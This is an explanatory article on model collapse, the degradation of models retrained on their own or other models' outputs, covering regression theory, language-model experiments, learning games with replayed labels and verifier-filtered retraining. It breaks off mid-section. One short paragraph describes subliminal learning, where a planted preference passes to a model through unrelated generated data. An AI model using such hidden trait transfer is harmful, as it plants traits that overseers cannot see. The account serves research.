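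v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. After 100 rounds it is 1.635.

The same results hold for fitting a line, or a plane in many dimensions, by least squares. *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) derives the steady growth under replacement, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves the limit under accumulation. In the second paper, every round reuses the same inputs with new labels. With 10 input variables and 111 data points per round, the first model's average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is a tenth of the noise variance. After 100 rounds, it is 10 times the noise variance under replacement but less than 0.165 times under accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained small language models.

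By round 100 only 1 per cent of the accumulated data comes from people, but the model stays in place because its outputs do not push it in any particular direction on average and each new batch is a smaller part of the total. More data alone would not keep it stable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe an intermediate case, which they credit to Dohmatob and colleagues, in which each round discards the old data but generates a dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been. The variance then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches 5.2 after 100 rounds and has no upper limit.

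Accumulation does not repair earlier errors either, and the first error, e₁, remains at full size in every later estimate. Removing it requires new information, such as more human data or a verifier. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a verifier to this kind of regression.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends both results to a wide family of statistical models, including logistic regression, which predicts probabilities. It expresses the limit as an efficiency of at least 60 per cent, meaning that after any number of accumulated rounds, the model is at least about as accurate as one trained on only 60 per cent of the original human data. The proof assumes that the true process belongs to the family being fitted, that the inputs always come from the same known distribution, and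 that each dataset is large.

The coin example shows why dataset size matters. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.7, and each round replaces the data with ten tosses sampled from the latest estimate. The variance of the estimate after T rounds is 0.21 × (1 − 0.9ᵀ). It grows almost in proportion to T at first but levels off at 0.21, because eventually all ten tosses land the same way. The estimated chance of heads is then 0 or 1, and the other result can never appear again, although the average estimate over many runs is still 0.7.

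Dey and Donoho also simulated a method in which each model trains on a random selection from the accumulated data, so that the computation needed for training does not grow. Over 100 rounds the variance seemed to level off above π²/6 times its first value, but they could not tell whether it would keep rising slowly. In tests with real data, they trained logistic regressions on features that neural networks had extracted from images. The loss on new images rose under both methods, but more slowly under accumulation.

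### What changes in a neural network

The lemma assumes that training finds the minimum of the total loss, that the penalty keeps its size as data are added, and that the set of possible functions stays the same. Xiang and Wahba say their arguments also apply to neural networks with a penalty on the weights, but network training often breaks all three assumptions.

Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Suppose the one-point regression stops at w = 0.8 instead of 1, and then adds its prediction of 0.8 to the data. The minimum moves from 1 to 0.93, so further training moves w toward 0.93 instead of the 1 it would have approached with the human label alone. A network also has many minima. If training continues from one of them, adding the network's own exact predictions doesn't change the weights, because the error on those predictions is already zero. But if the developer restarts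 from new random weights, the network may reach a different minimum and answer other questions differently.

The penalty also often grows relative to the loss on the human data, because developers commonly average the loss over all training examples and keep the penalty's coefficient constant, as Dang and colleagues do in their regression. Adding the model's exact predictions to the training data then shrinks the fitted weights, even though all the human data remain.

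When a new generation of models has a different design, the set of functions it can fit also changes. Suppose an old model can only predict a constant and is trained on the points (0, 0) and (2, 2). It predicts 1 everywhere. A new model that can fit a sloping line would match both points exactly. But if the old model's predictions at 0 and 2 are added to the data, the new model's line runs from 0.5 at 0 to 1.5 at 2, so its error at each point is half the old model's.

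Mobahi and colleagues point out that very wide networks behave approximately like the regressions they analyse, but that real networks may not be wide enough. The analysis is also harder to apply to language models because their text consists of particular words rather than probabilities, so training on it is at best like adding sampled coin tosses. Developers often generate text in a way that favours the likelier words, which moves the model towards the case in the third row of the table.

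## Language models retrained on text that earlier models wrote

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports that when each language model learns from text the previous one wrote, rare cases disappear first and the output can eventually turn into nonsense. In this experiment, the best known on retraining language models, the models generated text in a way that favoured likelier words.

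The researchers started with OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset, used that model to write another, and so on. They published sample outputs up to generation 9. Every generation continued the same human-written blocks, so a perfect model would have reproduced the original articles each time.

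The models generated text with beam search, which keeps only the five most likely continuations at each step. This leaves out unlikely text even when the model's probabilities are correct. The experiment is therefore closer to the coin predictor that always records "heads" than to the one that draws its labels at random.

Shumailov and colleagues measured *perplexity* on Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on. A perplexity of 34 means that the next token is about as hard to predict as a random choice among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Fine-tuning OPT-125m on the human articles lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose when later generations trained on none of the original articles. The researchers describe the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. The degradation was minor when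 each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data. But those models made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the human text.

The decline is more obvious in the samples than in the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with Perpendicular Revival churches and muddled their dates. Generation 5 wrote a long list of languages, and generation 9 wrote a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases to check whether such repetition was causing the decline, but the later models then did even worse, and their perplexity was double the original.

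*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the perplexity graph in an earlier version of the paper. Perplexity rises at first, then falls and levels off between 12.5 and 50 per cent above the first model's, so the later models were clearly worse than the first but did not keep getting worse.

### Why rare cases go first

Suppose a loaded die shows a 2 only 1 per cent of the time and each other face 19.8 per cent of the time. A model estimates these probabilities by counting the results of 100 rolls. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the rolls is a 2, but the chance that they miss any particular one of the other faces is less than one in a billion. If no 2 is rolled, the model gives 2 a probability of zero. Its own rolls then never include a 2, so any later model that learns only from those rolls also gives 2 a probability of zero.

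Shumailov and colleagues show that if the loop runs long enough, even common faces disappear until only one face remains, and that each face's chance of being the last one equals its original probability. The 2 is therefore lost in 99 per cent of runs and is the only face left in the other 1 per cent. Its average share across all runs stays at 1 per cent, as the martingale property requires.

The die loses faces only because each sample is finite. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and consider it the main cause of collapse. With larger samples, only rarer events are at risk of being lost. An event with a probability of one in a billion has the same 37 per cent chance of being missing from a sample of a billion items.

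They add two further sources of error that would remain even with unlimited data:

- *Functional expressivity error* occurs when the model cannot represent the data. If the data form two humps and the model can only draw one bell curve, it will put probability in the gap between the humps. On its own, this error happens only once, because the next model can copy a single bell curve exactly.
- *Functional approximation error* occurs when training does not find the best model available, for example because the learning algorithm prefers some solutions to others.

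Both can add new cases as well as remove old ones, which the die cannot do. If a network mistakenly gives high probability to text that people would not write, it will generate such text, and the next network will train on it. When Shumailov and colleagues used the first model to score text from later generations, they found more text that was highly predictable, but also some that the first model would never have produced. The jackrabbits are probably an example of the second kind rather than a common case that crowded out a rare one, since few articles on church towers mention rabbits.

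### Facts and definitions in the dispute

Soon after an early version of that paper appeared, Gerstgrasser and colleagues challenged the practice of discarding the older data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each round's model wrote as many new stories as the original set contained. The error on held-out original stories rose over the rounds when the new stories replaced the earlier ones, but for every model size they tried, it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests the effect of returning to a fixed source of text, which need not be written by people.

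When new stories replaced the old ones, models that generated stories at a low temperature, a setting that favours likelier words, deteriorated faster than those that sampled from their full probabilities. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with enough new ones to match the size of the accumulated set, the models still got worse, though more slowly, as the regression did.

Even with accumulation, error rose slowly in a type of image model trained on photographs of faces. The faces it generated no longer seemed to include details such as glasses, although they still varied in gender. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, with a different kind of model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation. They could not explain the difference.

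Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict them, since they find that collapse can occur even if only 1 per cent of the training data is synthetic (generated by a model). For a simple regression with plenty of data, they derive an error of about

σ²d/n + p²c².

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, d is the number of input variables, n is the total number of examples and p is the share of those examples that are synthetic. The quantity c² is the average squared gap between the rule behind the synthetic labels and the correct rule. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error cannot fall below p²c².

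Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 input variables. With a synthetic share of 10 per cent, the floor is 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples. With a share of 1 per cent, the floor is 0.0001, which the ordinary error reaches only at a million examples. So a synthetic share of 1 per cent eventually stops further data from helping, but only once the error is very small.

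Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2 language models on children's stories. When the training text included model-written stories, the models improved more slowly as the amount of text grew. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but in this experiment it was only delayed. In a test without any original stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones on smaller datasets and worse on larger ones.

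The two theories differ in what they assume about the synthetic labels. In the regression of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model's error comes from noise in a finite sample, so a larger original sample reduces it. Dohmatob and colleagues hold c² fixed while the dataset grows, as if the model that wrote the labels made an error that no amount of data could correct. Both results follow from their assumptions, and which assumption fits a language model better probably depends on how the model generates text. Beam search, for example, would continue to omit unlikely phrases however much data the model had trained on.

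*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies models trained by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, with synthetic data gradually added to the original set. Under standard statistical conditions, these models can avoid collapse even as the original share of the data approaches zero. Without some of those conditions, they can collapse arbitrarily fast, even though all the original data remain.

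The rest of the dispute is largely about the word "collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, examined 28 publications and found eight definitions. They fall into three groups:

- Error on real data increases. Depending on the paper, any increase counts, or only a catastrophic one, or only one that continues without limit.
- The range of outputs changes. Variety may shrink to nothing, rare cases may disappear, whole types of output may disappear or merge, or the model may generate things that the original data would not contain.
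- Additional data helps less than it would if all the data were real.

Two groups of researchers agreed about what had happened to the images in one experiment but disagreed about whether it was collapse. The image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped increasing.

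Whether the models in the *Nature* experiment collapsed also depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues read the results as showing no collapse in the sense of unlimited error or vanished rare cases, but collapse in the sense of generating things the original model never would. *Strong Model Collapse* defines collapse by the value of additional data, so a model can collapse in that sense after a single round while its error stays small and stable. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) says that the field still has no general definition of collapse.

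Researchers would disagree about some facts even if they all used the same terms. They do not know why accumulation failed in the small image experiment, or whether large language models pass on errors that more data would not correct. They also disagree about whether developers will keep enough of their older data.

### Three rounds of self-training with OLMo-2

Most of these experiments used very small models. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026), Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues investigated why some studies report that models improve by training on their own text while others report collapse. Studies that found improvement had usually used capable models and carefully designed prompts, while those that found collapse had used small models and let them write freely. Nakamura and colleagues let capable models write freely. They used OLMo-2, a family of open models whose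 original training text is public, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights.

In each round, a model generated a billion tokens and continued its pre-training on them, and the next round started from the resulting weights. The model began each passage with no prompt, or with 3 or 64 tokens from its original training text. No human text was added to the training data, but the model started with what it had already learned from such text, so this was a milder form of replacement than training a new model from scratch.

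| Model | Average on six benchmarks | Perplexity on original text |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, before | 59.9 | 11.04 |
| 7 billion, after three rounds | 58.4 to 59.0 | 11.84 to 12.01 |
| 13 billion, before | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 13 billion, after three rounds | 63.1 to 63.6 | 10.07 to 10.24 |

Over the three rounds of naive self-training, the average score on benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense fell for both models with all three ways of starting a passage. Perplexity did not improve either, except that the larger model's fell temporarily to 9.32 after one round without prompts. However, a separate comparison of the same setting shows a slight rise, from 10.50 to 10.60.

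Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering the text. They had the smaller model write three times as much text as training required, then kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity under that same model. After one round, the low and middle thirds gave benchmark averages of 59.8 and 59.9, compared with 59.5 without filtering and 59.9 before training. Perplexity on the original text was slightly worse with each filter than without filtering. Filtering by the model's own probabilities may have prevented some of the damage to benchmark scores, but it did not raise them above their level before training. It also gave the model no outside information about which passages were correct.

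To check whether the training procedure was the problem, the researchers trained the same models on a billion tokens from existing training datasets instead of their own text. Perplexity improved for both models. The smaller model's benchmark average also rose, but the larger model's stayed at about 65, compared with 64.5 after a round of training on its own text.

Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between performance and the diversity of the generated text. The text's quality seems to explain performance better. GPT-4o was given passages from the original training text and passages that the smaller model had written without prompts. It chose the smaller model's passages 11 per cent of the time in the first round and 1 per cent in the third. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on people designing the prompts and selection methods,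 which add information that the model lacks.

This is good evidence against naive self-training at these sizes, but three rounds are too few to show whether the decline would continue or level off. The study also did not test accumulation. A fall of 1.5 points in the benchmark average could mean that 1.5 per cent of the answers changed from right to wrong, or that many more changed in both directions.

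### One outside data point

A result published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026 suggests that very little outside data might be enough to keep retraining stable. The preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), studies exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes models of coin tosses and die rolls. The averages of a few quantities, such as the share of heads, fully determine such a model.

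If each model is fitted by maximum likelihood only to samples from the previous one, the averages are bounded martingales, so they must eventually converge. They can converge only where sampling has no randomness left, so every model in the class collapses, as the coin does once all its tosses land the same way.

Suppose each round also includes one real toss, which has a 0.7 chance of being heads. The estimate can no longer get stuck, because a real toss will eventually restore whichever side has disappeared. Jangjoo and colleagues find that this can prevent collapse even when the number of model-generated samples in each round approaches infinity, although in ordinary statistics one extra data point among infinitely many would make no difference.

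A model that avoids collapse can still be inaccurate. For the coin, their formula gives an estimate that averages 0.7 over the long run but has a variance of 0.07, the same as an estimate from three real tosses. The estimate is above 0.95 about a fifth of the time. More model tosses per round make it change more slowly, but over just as wide a range. Avoiding collapse also requires a new real toss each round. If the developer kept adding the same recorded "heads", the estimate would go to 1.

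King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that a single outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases". The preprint qualifies this claim, stating that the effect depends on the model and on where the outside data come from. It also finds that in some models a *prior*, an initial assumption about which parameter values are likely, can prevent collapse without outside data. In a model of counts, however, the prior tested did not stop the predicted average from falling to zero, while one outside data point per round did.

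There are several reasons to doubt that the result carries over to language models:

- One toss tells you something about the coin's only parameter. One new document tells a language model nothing about most of the rare facts it might lose. Jangjoo and colleagues themselves find that variety shrinks faster in models with more parameters when there is no outside data.
- The theory assumes that fitting finds the best parameters and that the data greatly outnumber them. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks operate in a very different regime.
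- The model must sample from its actual probabilities. Suppose it records its likeliest answer instead, adding ten "heads" per round to one real toss. The new estimate is then either 10/11 or 1, so the real toss barely matters.

King's College London says that the published version also includes evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and that the team hopes to test larger networks. So far, the result shows that a tiny amount of outside data can matter far more when a model is retrained on its own outputs than in ordinary training, but not how much a language model would need.

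### Models that train on one another's outputs

The web pages used to train a model will include text from many different models, which can give it new information. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a language model, one on science questions and the other on school mathematics problems, and both on a shared collection of books. They then retrained both copies for up to 15 generations on different mixtures of this original data and text that the two models had generated.

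In tests with Meta's Llama 3.2 model of 1 billion weights, training on equal shares of original and generated data lowered the science model's error on mathematics from 2.0 to 1.4 and the mathematics model's error on science from 3.7 to 3.0. Each model's error on its own subject rose by 0.1. Without generated text, both models got worse at the other's subject. With only generated text, both still improved on the other's subject, but the mathematics model's error on mathematics rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

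Exchanging text filled gaps in each model's knowledge, but it also made the two models' answers more alike. On science prompts, a measure of similarity between their outputs rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with equal shares, but fell slightly when they did not exchange text. The models generated their text from prompts in the two subjects, so it was probably more useful to exchange than random web pages would have been.

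In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) analyse larger networks of models. They draw an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it, and treat human data and models that no longer change as stable sources. In each round, a model trains only on new data from its sources. Their theory covers regression and a broad class of other statistical methods. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of real data.

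Suppose model A learns from people, B learns only from A, and C learns only from itself. A and B remain stable, even though B never trains directly on human data, while C drifts further from the truth each round. If a fourth model, D, learns from both people and C, it collapses too, because a constant share of its data comes from C, which keeps drifting. But if C also starts learning from A, all four are stable. The proof concerns errors that build up over unlimited rounds, so it does not show that D would be noticeably worse after two or three.

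Training on another model's text can also change answers that seem unrelated to that text. Xie and Hu describe this effect, called *subliminal learning*. Researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. When they fine-tuned the original version of the model on these data, it acquired the same preference. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different originals. Because it can happen in a single round without reducing accuracy, it is a form of drift distinct from model collapse.

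### What developers do

Developers usually keep their existing data when they train a new model, rather than training only on what the last one wrote. Vu and colleagues compared published descriptions of the GPT, Llama and Phi models and found that developers had reused older datasets and added new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. This is closer to accumulation, although Vu and colleagues think developers more often train on a selection from the accumulated data, because training on all of it would cost too much. Companies have disclosed little about their training data since 2023, so it is hard to be sure.

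None of the experiments closely matches this practice. People continue to write new text, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues add no original stories after the first round. The developers of Phi generated textbook-style material for a purpose, while OLMo-2 generated text freely and the researchers filtered it only by perplexity. People also choose which model outputs to publish, which may remove some of the errors. However, model-written text may make up a large share of new text. Vu and colleagues cite a finding that it accounts for up to 40 per cent of content on some popular sites, such as Quora.

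Shumailov and colleagues recommend preserving the original data and tracking which text came from models. They also suggest that developers who collected web text before much of it was written by models may have a lasting advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues think that ordinary practice can prevent the most catastrophic outcomes, but they still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat and suggest measuring error on those cases separately.

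## A learner that cannot tell true labels from its own past answers

Developers who lose track of which data came from a model can train on its old errors without knowing it. Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in an Echo Chamber*, worked out how much this can cost a classifier in the worst case. They describe a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner starts with a *class*, a list of possible rules for labelling positions plus or minus, and one of these rules is correct. Each round has three steps:

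1. The learner commits to a hypothesis, which labels every position.
2. The adversary picks a position and gives a label for it. This is either the correct label or the label that one of the learner's earlier hypotheses gave.
3. If the label is correct and the current hypothesis disagrees with it, the learner has made a mistake. Nobody tells the learner this, or which kind of label it received.

The learner has a record of its earlier hypotheses. If none of them would have given the label it receives, the label must be correct. Otherwise, the label could be one of the learner's own past answers.

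### How copied labels create a trap

Suppose a million positions are in a row, and the correct label is plus up to some dividing line and minus after it. If every label the learner sees is correct, it can always predict as if the line were in the middle of the remaining possible range. Each mistake at least halves that range, so the learner makes at most about 20 mistakes.

Copied labels can make this method fail even with ten positions. The learner first guesses that 1 to 5 are plus. The adversary gives "8 is plus", which must be correct because there are no earlier hypotheses to copy. The line must now come after 8, 9 or 10, so the learner chooses the middle option and predicts plus up to 9. It has now given position 9 both labels, and either could still be correct. From the next round on, the adversary can ask about position 9 every time and give whichever label the learner does not predict.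 Each label matches an earlier hypothesis, so the learner cannot tell whether it is correct or just copied. The adversary can wait until the end to choose the correct rule, then pick the one that makes at least half of those labels correct.

Dmitriev and colleagues call such a position a trap. They prove that if a learner creates one in the first half of the game, the adversary can force a number of mistakes proportional to the length of the game.

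### Predicting plus only when it is certain

The *closure algorithm* avoids traps. With the dividing-line class, it starts by predicting minus everywhere, and it changes its hypothesis only when it receives a plus where it currently predicts minus. It then predicts plus at exactly those positions that are plus under every rule that fits the pluses it has accepted. With ten positions, a game might go like this:

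| Label received | Possible source | New hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| "4 is plus" | Must be correct | Plus on 1 to 4 |
| "2 is minus" | A copy of the first hypothesis | No change |
| "7 is minus" | Correct or a copy | No change |
| "3 is plus" | Correct, and perhaps also a copy | No change |
| "6 is plus" | Must be correct | Plus on 1 to 6 |

The region where the learner predicts plus only grows, so if it predicts minus at a position now, all its earlier hypotheses did too. A plus label at that position therefore cannot be a copy of one of its past answers and must be correct. The learner changes its hypothesis only in response to such labels, so every plus it predicts follows from correct labels, and any plus answer that comes back as a label is true. Its old minus answers may be wrong, but it never changes its hypothesis because of a minus. Ignoring a correct minus does no harm here, because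 the learner already predicts minus wherever plus is unproven.

This is stronger than cautious monotonicity, which requires stability only when a system's current conclusions return as premises. The closure algorithm also stays stable when answers it has since abandoned return as premises.

A stable learner can still be inaccurate. If the adversary gives only labels copied from the learner's past answers, the learner makes no mistakes under the rules of the game but learns nothing.

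### Counting the mistakes

Each mistake adds at least one position to the plus region, so with ten positions the learner makes at most ten mistakes. It can reduce this limit to five by starting with the line in the middle and moving it only when it has proof that the line is wrong. For example, if it learns that 8 is plus, it moves the line to just after 8 and never needs to move it left again.

The general limit is a number that Dmitriev and colleagues call the *Extended Threshold dimension*. Given an initial guess for every position, each rule can be described by the set of positions where it departs from the guess. These sets, together with all their intersections, form chains in which each set contains the one before it and at least one more position. The dimension is the number of steps in the longest chain, under the initial guess that makes this number smallest. For the ten positions,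 it is five.

Dmitriev and colleagues prove that the closure algorithm, given the best initial guess, never makes more mistakes than this dimension, and that no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Finding the best guess may take exponential time, however. For a million positions, the dimension is 500,000. A learner that could recognise copied labels would ignore them and return to the ordinary game, where all labels are correct, reducing its worst case from 500,000 mistakes to about 20.

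### When the learner must choose a rule from its class

The closure algorithm may predict a pattern that no rule in the class allows. Suppose each rule puts plus on at most two stretches of positions, and the learner has seen correct plus labels at positions 2, 5 and 8. One possible rule has plus on 2 to 5 and on 8, and another has plus on 2 and on 5 to 8. Both rules have plus only at 2, 5 and 8, so the closure algorithm predicts plus only there, although this makes three stretches.

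A *proper* learner, which must always choose a rule from the class, has to fill one of the gaps. If it fills the first, it predicts plus at 3 and 4. If it started by predicting minus everywhere, it has now given 3 and 4 both labels while their correct labels are still unknown, which creates a trap.

For a finite class, Dmitriev and colleagues prove that a proper learner can keep its mistakes bounded only if the class is almost closed under intersection. A class is closed under intersection if, for any two of its rules, some rule in the class labels plus exactly the positions that both label plus. "Almost" means that the class may first need a different initial guess, as when the line started in the middle. Without copied labels, a proper learner can keep its mistakes bounded for every finite class.

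### Generating text from replayed examples

In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study the same problem for systems that generate text. They build on a game introduced by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2024. A *language* in this game is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks a target language from a known collection and shows the generator one example from it per round. After each example, the generator outputs a string. It succeeds if, from some round on, every string it outputs belongs to the target language and has not yet appeared among the examples. In the replay version, the adversary may also show any string the generator has already output, even one outside the target language.

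There are three main versions of the requirement:

- *Uniform* generation must succeed after a fixed number of distinct examples, which is the same for every language in the collection.
- *Non-uniform* generation allows this number to depend on the target, but not on which examples the adversary shows or in what order.
- Generation *in the limit* allows the time of success to depend on the examples as well. In return, the adversary must eventually show every string in the target.

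Racca and colleagues also consider a proper generator, which names a language from the collection each round and must eventually name only languages contained in the target. The adversary can then replay any string from any language the generator has named. The table shows whether replay can make generation impossible where it would be possible without replay. A collection is countable if its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

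| Requirement | Finite collections | Countable collections | All collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No | No | No |
| Non-uniform | No | Yes | Yes |
| In the limit | No | No | Yes |
| Proper, in the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Where replay does no harm

Suppose an ordinary uniform generator needs five distinct examples. Ignoring every example that matches an earlier output would not be enough to protect it, because the adversary could show one genuine example and then only the generator's own outputs. The count of distinct examples shown would pass five, but the generator would have learned from only one.

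Racca and colleagues solve this by having the generator repeat the first example, which must be genuine, until it has received five distinct examples. During this phase, the adversary can replay only that first example, so all five are genuine. The generator then switches to the ordinary method, which from this point outputs only valid strings, so any later replay is also valid. The generator therefore needs no filter, and it needs no more examples than before.

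Generation in the limit has no fixed number of examples after which this initial phase could end. For countable collections, Racca and colleagues use an algorithm called *Witness Protection*, which ignores examples that match its past outputs and withholds certain strings that would distinguish one possible language from another. Suppose the target is either the even numbers or all positive whole numbers. The algorithm outputs only even numbers, which are valid in both cases. If 1 appears among the examples, it cannot be a replay, so the target must be all positive whole numbers. If that is the target, the adversary has to show 1 eventually.

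### Where replay makes generation impossible

Non-uniform generation lacks this guarantee, because the adversary never has to show the whole language. The impossibility proof uses one language that contains all the positive whole numbers and, for each n, another that contains the numbers from 1 to n, zero and all the negative whole numbers.

Suppose a generator needs five distinct examples to succeed on the positive numbers. The adversary shows 1 to 5. The generator must now output a new positive number, perhaps 6. The adversary shows that number as the next example and does the same with every later output. But the target could also be the language with 1 to 5, zero and the negative numbers, in which case 6 and everything after it are the generator's own errors. As the distinct examples accumulate, they eventually exceed the number the generator needs for that language too. The generator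 must then output a new number that belongs to both languages, which is impossible because they share only 1 to 5 and all five have already appeared.

For some uncountable collections, a single replayed string makes even generation in the limit impossible. In Racca and colleagues' example, the longest in a series of marker strings shows which number the generator should watch for. The adversary leads the generator to output a longer marker and then replays it, so the generator cannot tell which number to watch for.

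Proper generation can fail with only a few languages. Racca and colleagues gave an example with four, and Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, reduced it to three, with a computer-checked proof. All three languages contain the same infinite set of strings, *T*. One adds the strings *a* and *b*, another adds *a* and *c*, and the last adds *b* and *c*. Suppose the first example comes from *T* and the generator names the language with *a* and *b*. The adversary then shows all of *T* plus *a*, *b* and *c*. These examples fit the language with *a* and *c* if *b* is a replay, and the language with *b* and *c* if *a* is a replay.

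The generator sees the same examples in both cases, so it must settle on a language contained in both targets. No language in the collection is contained in their intersection, which is T plus c. A generator that outputs individual strings would not have this problem, since it could keep choosing new strings from T.

Li and Zhang also show that a proper generator can handle a finite collection exactly when, for every possible first example, there is a safe language to name first. A language is safe if, whenever several of the remaining targets differ only inside it, some language in the collection is contained in all of those targets.

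### Watermarks, data cleaning and real training

Racca and colleagues compare ignoring replayed examples to cleaning training data and to *watermarking*, in which a developer adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text so that software can later recognise the text. They compare withholding certain strings to filtering a model's outputs.

But the generator in their game already recognises every string it has output, though it cannot tell whether a given string also belongs to the target language. A watermark could provide some of that information, because a person who happened to write the same passage would be unlikely to reproduce the watermark's pattern. This would help only if the genuine examples still covered everything the generator needed to learn.

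Several assumptions separate these results from real training:

- Replayed outputs are exact copies. In practice people edit and paraphrase model text, mix it with their own and use text from other models, so a filter for exact matches would miss much of it.
- All other data are correct. If a person wrongly labelled 9 as plus, the closure algorithm would predict plus on 1 to 9 and never retract it. For generation, *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) shows that errors from outside need not be fatal. Every countable collection remains generatable in the limit despite infinitely many wrong examples and omissions, if they are infrequent enough.
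- The generator can succeed without producing much variety. If the target is all positive whole numbers, a generator that outputs only new even numbers succeeds. The loss of rare cases, a main symptom of model collapse in experiments, would not count as failure. Withholding strings could even make it worse.
- An adversary chooses the data. The impossibility results show that no method works against every sequence of examples, but ordinary web data might never contain the harmful sequences.

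Racca and colleagues also leave out how networks learn, and their generators are deterministic. Generation in the limit sets no bound on how long a method can take to succeed, so a method that works in theory could be too slow to be useful.

Dmitriev and colleagues suggest more realistic versions of their game. The learner could draw its labels at random from its predicted probabilities, or a copied label could enter the data only after several earlier hypotheses had agreed on it. They also propose guaranteeing a known number of correct labels, since people have often checked a small share of the labels in real datasets. How much each change would reduce the number of mistakes is still unknown.

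## Retraining on outputs that an imperfect verifier has accepted

The learner in the echo-chamber game has to determine for itself which labels are reliable. Developers often use a verifier for this, but the verifier may also make errors. Yi and colleagues study a loop in which a model generates data, a biased verifier filters them, and the model retrains on the data that pass.

### How the loop works

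The task is linear regression. Each correct output y is x·θ* plus random noise, where x is a list of inputs and θ* is the list of correct weights. The verifier has only a rough idea of these weights, which Yi and colleagues represent as a ball with centre θc and radius r. The correct weights lie somewhere inside the ball. The distance from θc to θ* is the verifier's *bias*, and r determines its *selectivity*, with a smaller radius making it stricter. It accepts a data point if

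|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc.

Here x·θc is the verifier's predicted output, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and σc is an allowance for noise. The verifier returns only yes or no, not θc or r.

The developer fits the first model to human data. In each later round, the model generates outputs by adding noise to its own predictions, the verifier filters them, and the developer fits the next model only to the accepted outputs. Yi and colleagues choose the inputs so that the problem splits into separate problems, each with one number to estimate.

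Suppose one of these numbers is 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the first estimate is 1.5. The verifier accepts outputs within 1.4 of its centre, 2.3, which means from 0.9 to 3.7. The model's outputs form a bell curve around 1.5, so 27 per cent fall below 0.9 and only 1 per cent exceed 3.7. The verifier therefore rejects mostly low outputs. The accepted outputs average about 1.9, which becomes the next estimate.

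### Why one round can help

Without a verifier, the estimate would stay at 1.5 on average. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that larger samples of unfiltered outputs can keep a model's error close to its starting level but cannot reduce it. A verifier can reduce the error because its answers contain information that the model lacks.

Suppose first that the verifier has no bias, so its centre is 2. If the first estimate is the average of n human measurements, its squared error averages 1/n. An interval of this width roughly halves the distance to the centre, which cuts the squared error to about 1/(4n). The noise in m accepted outputs adds back about 1/(2m), so the round reduces the error even when m equals n. Even unlimited outputs wouldn't remove the error completely, because the model generated them around the first estimate rather than around 2.

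Moving the centre to 2.3 adds a bias of about 0.15, or 0.0225 when squared. With plenty of accepted outputs, the round helps only if 0.75/n is greater than 0.0225, so n must be below about 33. The same verifier would improve an estimate based on 10 human measurements and worsen one based on 100. Yi and colleagues prove the general version of this trade-off between variance and bias.

### Many rounds lead to the verifier's centre

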